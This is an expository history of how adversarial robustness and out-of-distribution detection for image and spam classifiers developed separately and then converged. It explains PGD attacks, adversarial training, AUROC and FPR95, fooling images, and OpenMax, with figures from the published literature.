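# Why adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution detection were studied separately, and how they came together

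## The two problems and how each is measured

Adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution detection are areas of machine learning research that deal with classifiers' confident mistakes on unexpected inputs. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Adversarial robustness is its ability to keep answering correctly when someone has altered the input to fool it. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of detecting that an input is unlike anything in the training data, so that the system can decline to answer. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one, which usually means that its class is absent from the training data.

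Most experiments in both areas use photographs, and two datasets turn up again and again. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, among them airplanes, birds, dogs and trucks. SVHN holds pictures of house numbers from Google Street View, as *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it. A house number belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has no correct answer to give for one. Suppose such a classifier, with an OOD detector attached, meets three pictures:

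| Picture | Right response | Field that studies the case |
|---|---|---|
| A dog, slightly altered to mislead the system | Classify it as a dog | Adversarial robustness |
| An ordinary photograph of a house number | Reject it | OOD detection |
| A house number, slightly altered to mislead the system | Reject it | Robust OOD detection, a smaller area where the two fields overlap |

A slightly altered picture should get the same response as the original because the alteration is too small to change what the picture shows. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) make this part of their definition in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*: a small perturbation leaves an ID input in-distribution and an OOD input out-of-distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) treat natural damage the same way in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors, so a classifier should still label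 a blurry picture of a dog as a dog.

### Softmax confidence

For each picture x the classifier computes one number per class, z₁ to z₁₀. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If a picture gets 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for each of the other eight classes, the confidence is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³ + 8), or about 84%. If the dog number rises from 5 to 7, the confidence rises to 97.5%, because the exponential function magnifies differences.

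The ten probabilities always add up to 1, and there is no option for "none of these". The classifier therefore assigns a picture of a house number to one of its ten classes, and its confidence may well be high. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

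### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an ID input that somebody has changed slightly, and on purpose, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Write the original picture as x, the change as δ and the predicted class as f(x), and assume that f(x) was correct to begin with. Then

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne f(x).$$

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget. The most widely studied norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this budget for its leaderboard because changes of that size should leave the true label the same. The budget and the attacker's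 knowledge make up the threat model. Croce and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole network.

The standard way to search for a harmful δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability.

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Work out for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it a small fixed step in that direction.
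3. If any value has strayed more than ε from the original, put it back to the limit. Return to step 2, a set number of times.

In symbols, one round of steps 2 and 3 is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where y is the correct class, θ the network's parameters, L the loss, α the step size and Π the operation of putting stray values back. The attack climbs the loss despite its name, which comes from descending on the loss with its sign reversed.

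Adversarial training turns this attack into a defence. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep it small after an attacker has made each picture as harmful as the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum for each batch of training pictures, and an ordinary training step then updates the network on the perturbed batch. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, using seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. With ordinary training, the network classified 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 87.3%, and the network classified only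 45.8% of the pictures correctly after a 20-step PGD attack had perturbed them.

The 45.8% is a robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right under attack. A picture should count only if no δ within the budget makes the classifier answer wrongly. Checking this exactly does not scale to large networks, so published figures come from particular attacks, and whenever an attack misses a harmful δ, the picture is wrongly counted as robust. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues point out. The gap can be large. The same adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. Because weak attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, Croce and colleagues also invite adaptive attacks, which evaluators design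 for a specific defence using knowledge of how it works.

### OOD scores, AUROC and FPR95

An OOD detector computes a score S(x) for an image x and compares it with a threshold τ. If S(x) ≥ τ, the detector accepts the image as ID and passes it to the classifier. Otherwise, it rejects it as OOD. A higher score here means the image is more ID-like, though some papers, including Zhang and colleagues' paper, reverse the scale.

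The simplest score is the softmax confidence itself, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. It is a post-hoc detector, meaning that it works with an existing classifier without retraining. This score can be useful despite the 91% confidence on random noise, because a detector only needs ID pictures to score higher than OOD pictures, and they mostly do. When Hendrycks and Gimpel showed a CIFAR-10 classifier photographs of scenes, its average confidence was 72%, far too high for pictures with no correct class. The confidence still separated scenes from CIFAR-10 pictures well, with an AUROC of 95%.

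AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random scores give 50%.

For example, if three CIFAR-10 pictures have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three house numbers have scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, there are nine pairs of one CIFAR-10 picture and one house number. The pictures at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all three house numbers, which gives six pairs in the right order. The picture at 0.6 scores higher than the house numbers at 0.4 and 0.3, but not the one at 0.7. Eight of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%.

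Suppose an attacker now perturbs the house numbers and raises each of their scores by 0.25, to 0.95, 0.65 and 0.55. The pictures at 0.9 and 0.8 now outscore two house numbers each, and the picture at 0.6 outscores one. Five of the nine pairs are still in the right order, so the AUROC is 56%, barely better than chance. If the attacker can also perturb the CIFAR-10 pictures and lower each of their scores by 0.2, to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, only three pairs are still in the right order. The AUROC is then 33%, which is worse than chance and means the detector tends to rank house numbers as more ID-like than the pictures it should accept.

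AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a detector in use needs a single one. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Three CIFAR-10 pictures are too few for a 95% cutoff, so this example uses a threshold that accepts all three at their original scores. That threshold is 0.6, and the detector wrongly accepts one in three house numbers. After the attacker adds 0.25 to the house numbers' scores, it accepts two in three.

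An attack can worsen a detector's FPR95 much more than its AUROC, so AUROC alone can understate the damage. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), an attack with a budget of 16, twice the usual, doubled a detector's FPR95 while its AUROC fell by only 6.72%.

FPR95 is also hard to compare across papers because, unlike AUROC, it depends on which inputs count as positive. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, counts ID inputs as positive. Zhang and colleagues, in the version that followed, count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists an AUROC of 91.18% and an FPR95 of 25.96% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN for the Mahalanobis detector, which scores an input by its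 distance from the training classes in the network's internal features. That FPR95 would mean the detector accepts about a quarter of the SVHN house numbers if ID inputs are the positives, or rejects about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 pictures if OOD inputs are.

### Attacks on the classifier and attacks on the detector

A system with a classifier and a detector gives an attacker two things to aim at. PGD against the classifier raises the loss until, say, the dog comes out as a cat. PGD against the detector follows the gradient of the OOD score instead. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, write the two possible attacks as

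$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} S(x+\delta) \;\text{ for an OOD input}, \qquad \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} S(x+\delta) \;\text{ for an ID input}.$$

An attacker can create an adversarial OOD input by raising the score of a house number image until the detector accepts it. Lowering the score of a dog image can make the detector reject it, even though the classifier might have labeled it correctly. Chen and colleagues illustrate both attacks with road signs. The detector accepts a perturbed mailbox, the classifier labels it a stop sign, and the system takes the wrong action. If the detector rejects a perturbed stop sign, the system fails to act when it should.

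The attacker's target also separates two joint problems that *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), calls robust OOD detection and unified robustness. Robust OOD detection is OOD detection that still works when an attacker perturbs inputs to deceive the detector. Unified robustness means that one method handles both adversarial examples aimed at the classifier and unperturbed OOD inputs. In the running example, such a method must handle the perturbed dog and the plain house number, but not the perturbed house number. Some of these methods classify the dog correctly, while others only flag it as suspect.

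That omission is serious because a detector can be nearly perfect on unperturbed OOD images and useless on perturbed ones. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) tested a detector trained with extra outlier images. It separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with an AUROC of 99.68%. When they perturbed the SVHN images with 40 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, the AUROC fell to 0.00%, meaning that the detector ranked virtually every pair of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images in the wrong order. Softmax confidence does little better. At the same budget, Stoica and colleagues measured an AUROC of 3.76% for it, averaged over several OOD datasets.

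A robust classifier helps somewhat. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that perturbs only ID pictures. Its AUROC on the unperturbed house numbers started lower, at 80.11%, and fell to 67.30% when they perturbed the house numbers and to 51.83% when they perturbed the CIFAR-10 pictures too. A two-dimensional toy problem in the same paper suggests why the protection is incomplete. Adversarial training on ID points gave the right class everywhere an attacker could move those points, but it left spots around the outliers that the detector still accepted, because the training had not pushed outliers towards them.

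To test whether a detector is robust, an evaluator therefore has to attack the detector itself. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reports that some evaluators have attacked the classifier instead. A perturbation that changes the classifier's label from dog to cat may barely change the OOD score, so passing such a test does not show that the detector is robust to attacks on that score.

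## The two research communities before 2017

Adversarial robustness grew out of computer security, and OOD detection grew out of older work on the reliability of pattern recognizers in use. Security researchers studied opponents, typically spammers, who wanted the classifier to fail. Reliability researchers worried that, even without an opponent, a machine would eventually receive an input its designers had not planned for. Both lines of research reached deep neural networks in the mid-2010s, and by then each had its own conventions about what data to use and what counted as a test.

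### Spam filters and their opponents

Many spam filters of the early 2000s learned how often each word occurred in spam and in legitimate mail, then judged a new message by adding up the evidence from its words. A sender could exploit this by padding the message with words that are common in legitimate mail. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that a second learning program could find which words would get a message past the filter.

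In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu observed the same year that there was relatively little research on such attacks. Filter developers mostly reacted to spammers' latest tactics. Wittel and Wu took a short spam message that two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, both caught, and made 1,000 copies, each padded with 100 common English words. SpamBayes passed 943 of the copies as legitimate, while CRM114 passed none.

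Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned the contest into a game with two players. Suppose x is a spam message that the filter catches, and x′ is the cheapest altered version that gets through. The spammer sends x′ if

$$W(x, x') < \Delta U,$$

where W is the cost of the alterations and ΔU is what the spammer gains from getting the message delivered. In the simplest scenario each added word cost 1 and a delivered message was worth 20, which let the spammer add up to 20 words. This limit does the job that the perturbation budget ε does for images, although it comes from the spammer's costs and has nothing to do with what a human viewer can see.

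Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages the list had received. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 when the spammer could add words. They then built a filter that accounted for the spammer's likely changes to each message, and it missed 93. The test favored this filter, because it was given the spammer's costs and strategy, while the spammer still assumed an ordinary filter. When both sides continued adapting to each other, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels.

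Researchers already had methods for data that change over time, a problem they called concept drift, but Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that these methods do not let the change be "a function of the classifier itself". This is probably the clearest early statement of the difference between the two fields. An adversarial example exists only because of a particular classifier, whereas an out-of-distribution input, such as a picture of a house number, exists whether or not anyone has trained a classifier on CIFAR-10. Dalvi and colleagues also tested ordinary change by training their filters on the linguistics list and running them on a different collection of emails. The filters did only marginally worse than when they were trained on that second collection, yet they could fail badly against an opponent who added 20 words.

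The spammer in this game knows the filter completely. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called this assumption unrealistic and studied an attacker who can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They proved that, for a common class of filters, such an attacker can use a reasonable number of tests to find a disguise that changes at most twice as many words as necessary. They then trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labeled by hand. When the attack worked, more than half of the disguises it found required at most 17% more word changes than the minimum. The typical number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker tried. The attack could not get started in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

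Lowd and Meek felt they had to justify working out how a spammer could evade a filter. They argued that nobody can fix a classifier's weaknesses without first learning what they are, and research on adversarial robustness has worked on that basis since.

### From malware to deep networks

Both of these papers appeared at KDD, a data mining conference, but the community that formed around the subject met mostly at computer security events. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces its history. In 2006, Marco Barreno and colleagues questioned whether machine learning was suitable where someone wants it to fail, and divided the possible attacks into those on the training data and those on a finished classifier. A workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments followed in 2007 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security,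 reached its tenth edition in 2017.

By 2010 researchers knew that linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence as the spam filters did, were easy to evade. Some hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested this in 2013 with a detector for malicious PDF files. The most aggressive evasion they could think of worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they attributed this to the classifier's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli point out that this conclusion was mistaken because the attack was good enough to fool linear classifiers but too simple to fool nonlinear ones. A classifier that withstands an attack designed for a different kind of model may still fail against one designed for it. Evaluators make a similar mistake when they test an OOD detector by attacking the classifier.

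In 2013, Biggio and colleagues attacked nonlinear classifiers by following the gradient of the classifier's output, the principle behind PGD. They evaded both neural networks and nonlinear support vector machines, a type of classifier that was popular before deep learning. One of their datasets was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Šrndić and Laskov then used this attack successfully against PDF malware detectors like the one they had thought robust.

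Christian Szegedy and colleagues found much the same attack in the same year without looking for it. They wanted to know which features of a photograph a deep network relies on, so they searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a different label. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly, but a person could hardly see the changes they found. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the phenomenon to deep networks behaving too much like linear functions, and introduced a one-step attack fast enough to use during training. Both groups published at ICLR, a conference for deep learning researchers, and "adversarial example" became the usual name for the phenomenon.

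Biggio and Roli object that a growing number of papers implicitly date the field from 2014 and rediscover things that security researchers already knew. Their examples include iterative attacks with projected gradients and attacks on a substitute model when the real one is out of reach, both of which deep learning researchers reinvented. Adversarial training also has a forerunner, since Dalvi and colleagues retrained their spam filter against simulated attacks in 2004. Biggio has a stake in this as the lead author of the 2013 attack, but the dates support his claim.

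Still, the spam papers did not contain the finding that made Szegedy's paper famous, which was that changes nobody could see could make a network mistake one object for another. In a padded spam message, the reader can see the padding. Biggio and Roli grant that the two discoveries started from different premises, and these also affected what people measured. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would fool the network, which is a sensible way to study how unstable it is. A security evaluation sets a budget for how much the attacker may change the input and measures the worst result within it. Biggio and Roli recommended repeating this for larger and larger budgets and plotting the classifier's accuracy against the budget, because a classifier that beats another on unaltered inputs may do worse than it once an attacker can alter them.

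### Reject options, novelty and unknown classes

The reliability line is older. In 1970 C. K. Chow, who had worked on machines for reading characters, published an analysis of when a recognizer should refuse to answer. Say that a wrong answer costs 1, a refusal costs t and a right answer costs nothing. If the recognizer picks the most probable class, it is wrong with probability 1 − max P(i | x), and that is also its expected cost. Refusing is cheaper whenever

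$$\max_i P(i \mid x) < 1 - t.$$

With t = 0.1, the machine should answer only if its answer is at least 90% likely to be correct. It should reject a scrawl that might be a 4 or a 9, so that a person can look at it.

Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are right, but they cover only a fixed list of classes. The rule handles the scrawl well but cannot handle a letter Q on a form that should contain only digits, because it assumes that one of the ten digits is correct.

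Christopher Bishop took up that second case in a 1994 paper on novelty detection. He was working with a neural network that monitored the flow of oil through pipelines. Such a network might pass its tests and still give unreliable outputs in routine use, even if nobody tampered with its inputs. Bishop proposed estimating p(x), the density of the training data around an input, separately from the network's answer. A low density means that the training data contained few or no similar inputs, so the output deserves less trust however definite it looks. The paper appeared in an engineering journal, and its readers had to decide whether to install such a network.

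One-class methods learn a boundary around examples of a single kind, usually normal ones, and flag whatever falls outside it, without using a classifier. They suit problems where abnormal cases are rare or too varied to collect, such as machinery faults. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues adapted support vector machines for this purpose in 2001, and David Tax and Robert Duin published a closely related method in 2004.

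Computer vision researchers came to the problem through object and face recognition. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Walter Scheirer and colleagues pointed out that nearly all recognition experiments were "closed set", meaning that every class in the test had also appeared in training. In open set recognition, the test also contains unknown classes, and the system has to recognize the known ones and reject the others. A linear classifier is badly suited to this because it divides the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary and labels everything on one side "dog", including regions infinitely far from any dog in the training data. Scheirer and colleagues called the danger of labeling such regions "open space risk" and proposed minimizing it together with the ordinary training error. Their method added a second boundary parallel to the first, so that only inputs between the two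 were labeled "dog".

They also defined a measure of how hard an open set test is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

Here N counts the classes in training, in the test, and among those the system is supposed to recognize. For a system trained on ten classes that has to recognize those ten, openness is 0 if the test contains no others and about 18% if it also contains ten unknown classes. Tests in this line of work are made harder by adding unfamiliar classes. The openness formula has no term for an attacker's budget or knowledge, which security researchers increase to make their tests harder.

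Open set recognition became a field of its own, and some of its work appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, which had published the 2013 paper. Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult later extended it to deep networks with OpenMax, which replaces the softmax and adds an "unknown" option.

### Intrusion detection, where anomalies had authors

Some intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer or network for signs of a break-in, do not fit this division. They use anomaly detection, learning what normal activity looks like and raising an alarm at anything else. This is the task Bishop set himself with the oil pipelines, except that the abnormal activity comes from a person who wants it to look normal.

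By 2002, several security researchers had already studied how intruders might evade systems that monitor network traffic. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) examined systems that monitor the programs running on a single machine, which had received much less scrutiny. Wagner and Soto's main test case was a detector called pH, which they chose largely because its full source code was available. pH recorded the requests that each program normally makes to the operating system and treated unfamiliar patterns as suspect. They modified an existing attack so that pH no longer detected it.

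They also criticized their colleagues for usually testing new intrusion detectors against the attacks that were popular at the time. Once a detector becomes popular, intruders have a reason to change their behavior, and the detector may stop catching them. Wagner and Soto asked the field to work more like cryptographers, who expect others to try to break their systems and trust the ones that hold up.

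That complaint would apply to most later research on OOD detection if "attacks" were replaced with "OOD inputs". The idea of attacking an anomaly detector was published at a major security conference fourteen years before OOD detection had its standard baseline. Intrusion detection researchers had to consider such attacks because of their application, but researchers working on digits, oil flow or photographs of objects could do useful work for years without considering them.

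### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel, who supplied this baseline, treat two problems together. The first is to predict whether a classifier has got an input wrong, which is close to Chow's question. The second is to tell whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, which is close to Bishop's. They use the softmax confidence for both, which amounts to Chow's rule with the network's softmax output in place of the true probabilities. On CIFAR-10, this score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%, even though the wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%.

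For the second problem they needed OOD inputs, and their solution was to take them from datasets that other people had built for other purposes. Train a classifier on one dataset, then show it the test set of that dataset mixed with pictures from another. The scenes they showed to the CIFAR-10 classifier came from SUN, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of places. For the MNIST digits they used handwritten characters from Omniglot and printed letters from a set called notMNIST. They made other tests by generating random noise, and for some text datasets by holding back a few of the topics during training. They did the same for written language and for speech:

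| Training data | OOD data | Average confidence on OOD data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Scenes (SUN) | 72% | 95% |
| MNIST digits | Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST digits | Printed letters (notMNIST) | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 95% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |
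| English speech | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |

The digit classifier was 92% confident, on average, about letters of the alphabet, but was usually even more confident about real digits. The method is weakest when the unfamiliar data resemble the training data, as weblogs resemble newspapers in style.

Hendrycks and Gimpel expected others to beat these figures, and they tried one improvement themselves. To a digit classifier they added a component trained to tell clean digits from ones they had blurred, rotated or covered in noise. For notMNIST, this method reached an AUROC of 100%, compared with 87% for the softmax score on the same network. They encouraged later researchers to choose their own datasets and networks and to report the softmax score alongside any new method.

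OOD did not yet have its current meaning. In their speech experiments, Hendrycks and Gimpel added restaurant, airport and train noise to ordinary recordings and treated the results as OOD, although a listener could still hear the speaker clearly. Version 1.5 of the OpenOOD benchmark instead treats damaged photographs as in-distribution, so a classifier is supposed to keep labeling them correctly.

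Later authors credit Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Their paper continues Chow's subject, but it cites neither Chow nor Bishop, and nothing on one-class methods or open set recognition. Biggio and Roli's complaint about forgotten predecessors could also be made about this field. The older work on confidence that Hendrycks and Gimpel cite comes largely from speech recognition and language processing, and they motivate the problem with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda. They describe the detection tasks as "underexplored", which was fair for deep networks but less so for pattern recognition as a whole.

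### The footnote on adversarial examples

Hendrycks and Gimpel define the second problem as predicting whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. Read literally, this definition might cover adversarial examples, but they exclude these in a footnote, saying that they consider the detection of adversarial examples in a separate work. That work is their other 2016 paper, on detecting adversarial images.

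The two problems were still studied separately at this stage, although some researchers were familiar with both. Hendrycks and Gimpel worked on both in the same year and thought them close enough to need a footnote. The introduction to their baseline paper cites Goodfellow's paper on adversarial examples as evidence that classifiers fail with high confidence, which is the reason they give for studying OOD detection. The choice of conference can't explain much of the separation by then, because the baseline paper appeared at ICLR in 2017, and Szegedy's and Goodfellow's papers had appeared there earlier.

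The footnote gives no reason for the split, but the experiments suggest one. SUN, Omniglot and notMNIST existed before anyone trained the paper's detectors, and testing a detector on them takes one pass over a fixed set of files. For an adversarial test, someone has to decide how much the attacker may know and change, and then make new inputs for each detector once that detector exists. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a method that anyone with two datasets could follow, and including an attacker would have complicated it. But a good result on their tasks could not show how a detector would perform against someone who knew how it worked.

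## Fooling images, an early problem that belonged to both

A fooling image is meaningless to people, yet a classifier assigns it to one of its classes with high confidence. It resembles an adversarial example because someone made it to get a high score from a classifier. It also resembles an OOD input because it belongs to none of the classes and should be rejected. The usual robustness test measures a perturbation budget from an original picture, which a fooling image doesn't have. OOD tests usually use ordinary collections of photographs, which don't contain fooling images.

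### Evolving pictures of nothing

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made fooling images for two existing networks. One was LeNet, a classifier of MNIST digits. The other was AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and had 1.3 million of them to learn from. Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which improves images through random changes and selection:

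1. For each class, keep the image that has received the highest confidence for that class so far.
2. Pick one of these images at random, copy it and make random changes to the copy.
3. Show the copy to the network. If it beats the image kept for any class, it takes that image's place. Return to step 2.

Nguyen and colleagues built the images in two ways. In the first, each pixel value changed independently, and the results looked like television static. In the second, a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) computed each pixel's color from its position, which gave patterns with symmetry and repetition. People had already bred recognizable pictures with CPPNs on the website PicBreeder by choosing the ones they liked, and the researchers had hoped their images would be recognizable too.

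"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" used evolutionary algorithms to produce images of static and patterns that networks would classify with high confidence. LeNet was soon 99.99% confident that both kinds of image were digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image that scored at least 99%. With patterns, the median reached 88.11% in 5,000 generations, which is about as confident as AlexNet is on real photographs. A third method, gradient ascent on the pixels, also reached 99.99%. It is in effect projected gradient descent (PGD) without an original picture or a limit on how much the pixels can change.

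Many of the patterns contained a fragment of the class they imitated, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Some repeated a fragment many times, and removing the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks tend to learn local features more than the overall structure of an object. Some images also fooled networks they had not been evolved against. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two ImageNet networks, gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet. That is far more than chance with 1,000 classes, so a fooling image depends only partly on the particular classifier it was evolved against.

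### Retraining with an extra class

Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding fooling images to the training set as a separate class. They added 6,000 CPPN patterns to MNIST as an eleventh class, trained a new network and ran evolution against it. The evolved images again reached 99.99% confidence. Repeating the cycle for 15 rounds did not help, even though fooling images made up a quarter of the training set by then.

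On ImageNet, retraining with fooling images did make the network harder to fool. The 9,000 fooling images formed a 1,001st class, about seven times the usual size, and the median confidence that newly evolved images could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had apparently learned to spot the style of CPPN images, whether or not they were meaningless, since it put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder pictures in the fooling class.

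Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation was that these networks learn only p(y | x), the probability of each class given the image. Such a network divides the space of possible images among its classes, and the region it labels "dog" can be far larger than the part that photographs of dogs occupy. Far from the region's boundary, the network can be confident even where it had no training data. A generative model, which also learns p(x), could lower its confidence wherever p(x) is low. Bishop had proposed much the same for his oil pipelines twenty years earlier. Nguyen and colleagues could not test the idea on images like ImageNet's because generative models did not scale to them in 2014.

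### Rubbish class inputs

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) responded that same month in an appendix to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They placed fooling images in an older category, the "rubbish class", which covers degenerate inputs that a person would not assign to any training class. Ideally, a classifier would spread its probability almost evenly over the classes for such an input. The traditional solution was to add an extra output for rubbish, much like the extra class that Nguyen and colleagues tried.

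Goodfellow and colleagues thought using evolution to produce fooling images was probably "overkill". They fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to an MNIST network and counted an error whenever it gave any class a probability above 50%. The error rate was 98.35%, and the average confidence on those errors was 92.8%. A CIFAR-10 network made errors on 93.4% of noise images. Even a linear classifier made errors on 59.8% of the MNIST-sized noise, so the problem is not limited to deep networks.

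With plain noise, though, the CIFAR-10 network labeled about half of its errors as frogs and none as airplanes. Nguyen and colleagues had set themselves the harder task of producing fooling images for every class. Goodfellow and colleagues managed this on CIFAR-10 by adding a single gradient step to the noise. An attempt succeeded 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class, and 75.3% of the time on average across all ten classes.

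They traced adversarial examples and rubbish to the same cause. Suppose a class's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, w · x, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score to

$$w \cdot (x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)) = w \cdot x + \varepsilon m n.$$

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If they run from 0 to 1 and a linear model's weights have an average size of 0.01, changing each value by the usual limit of 8/255, about 3% of its range, can raise the score by almost 1 and produce an adversarial example. A much larger change in the same direction produces an image unlike the training data, but the score keeps rising, so the model gives a confident answer about a meaningless image. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for this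 to apply.

A radial basis function (RBF) network, by contrast, is confident only near points it has learned. It made no errors on the noise. On adversarial digits it was still wrong 55.4% of the time, but its average confidence when wrong was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Low confidence is enough for a rubbish image, but an adversarial 4 is still a 4, and the network should classify it as one. Goodfellow likewise argues in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an undated article for a general machine learning audience, that refusing to process an adversarial example is better than mislabeling it but still gives an opponent, such as a spammer, some benefit. RBF networks were also not a general solution, because they generalize poorly and Goodfellow and colleagues had trouble training deep ones.

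In another experiment, they trained a network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, but it remained vulnerable to noise with one gradient step added, a weakness that a test on a fixed set of noise would have missed by giving the network a perfect score. They also attacked a generative model of MNIST digits, and it misclassified 97.5% of the adversarial examples. This shows that being generative does not make a classifier robust, but it does not refute Nguyen and colleagues' proposal to use p(x) to discount confidence.

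### OpenMax

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) approached fooling images from open set recognition. They took the images as evidence that a threshold on softmax confidence was not enough. Their replacement, OpenMax, uses the whole pattern of class scores, z₁ to z_N, that goes into the softmax. Its first three steps prepare the method, and the others run for every new image.

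1. Collect the training images that the network classifies correctly. For each class, average their lists of scores. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
2. Measure the distance from each of these images' scores to the mean of its class, and take the 20 largest distances.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to these distances. This gives a function Fᵢ(d), the estimated probability that an image at distance d from the mean of class i is an outlier.
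4. For a new image, rank the classes by score and shrink the ten highest scores. The class at rank r keeps a share ω of its score, and the shrinkage is greatest for the top class.
5. Add up what step 4 removed and make it the score of a new class, "unknown".
6. Apply the softmax to the revised scores. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

Steps 4 and 5 in symbols are

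$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{10 - r_i}{10}\,F_i(d_i), \qquad \hat z_i = \omega_i z_i, \qquad \hat z_0 = \sum_i (1 - \omega_i)\, z_i.$$

Bendale and Boult's printed formula has 1 − F in place of F. This is evidently a mistake, because it would shrink the scores of typical images and leave those of outliers unchanged.

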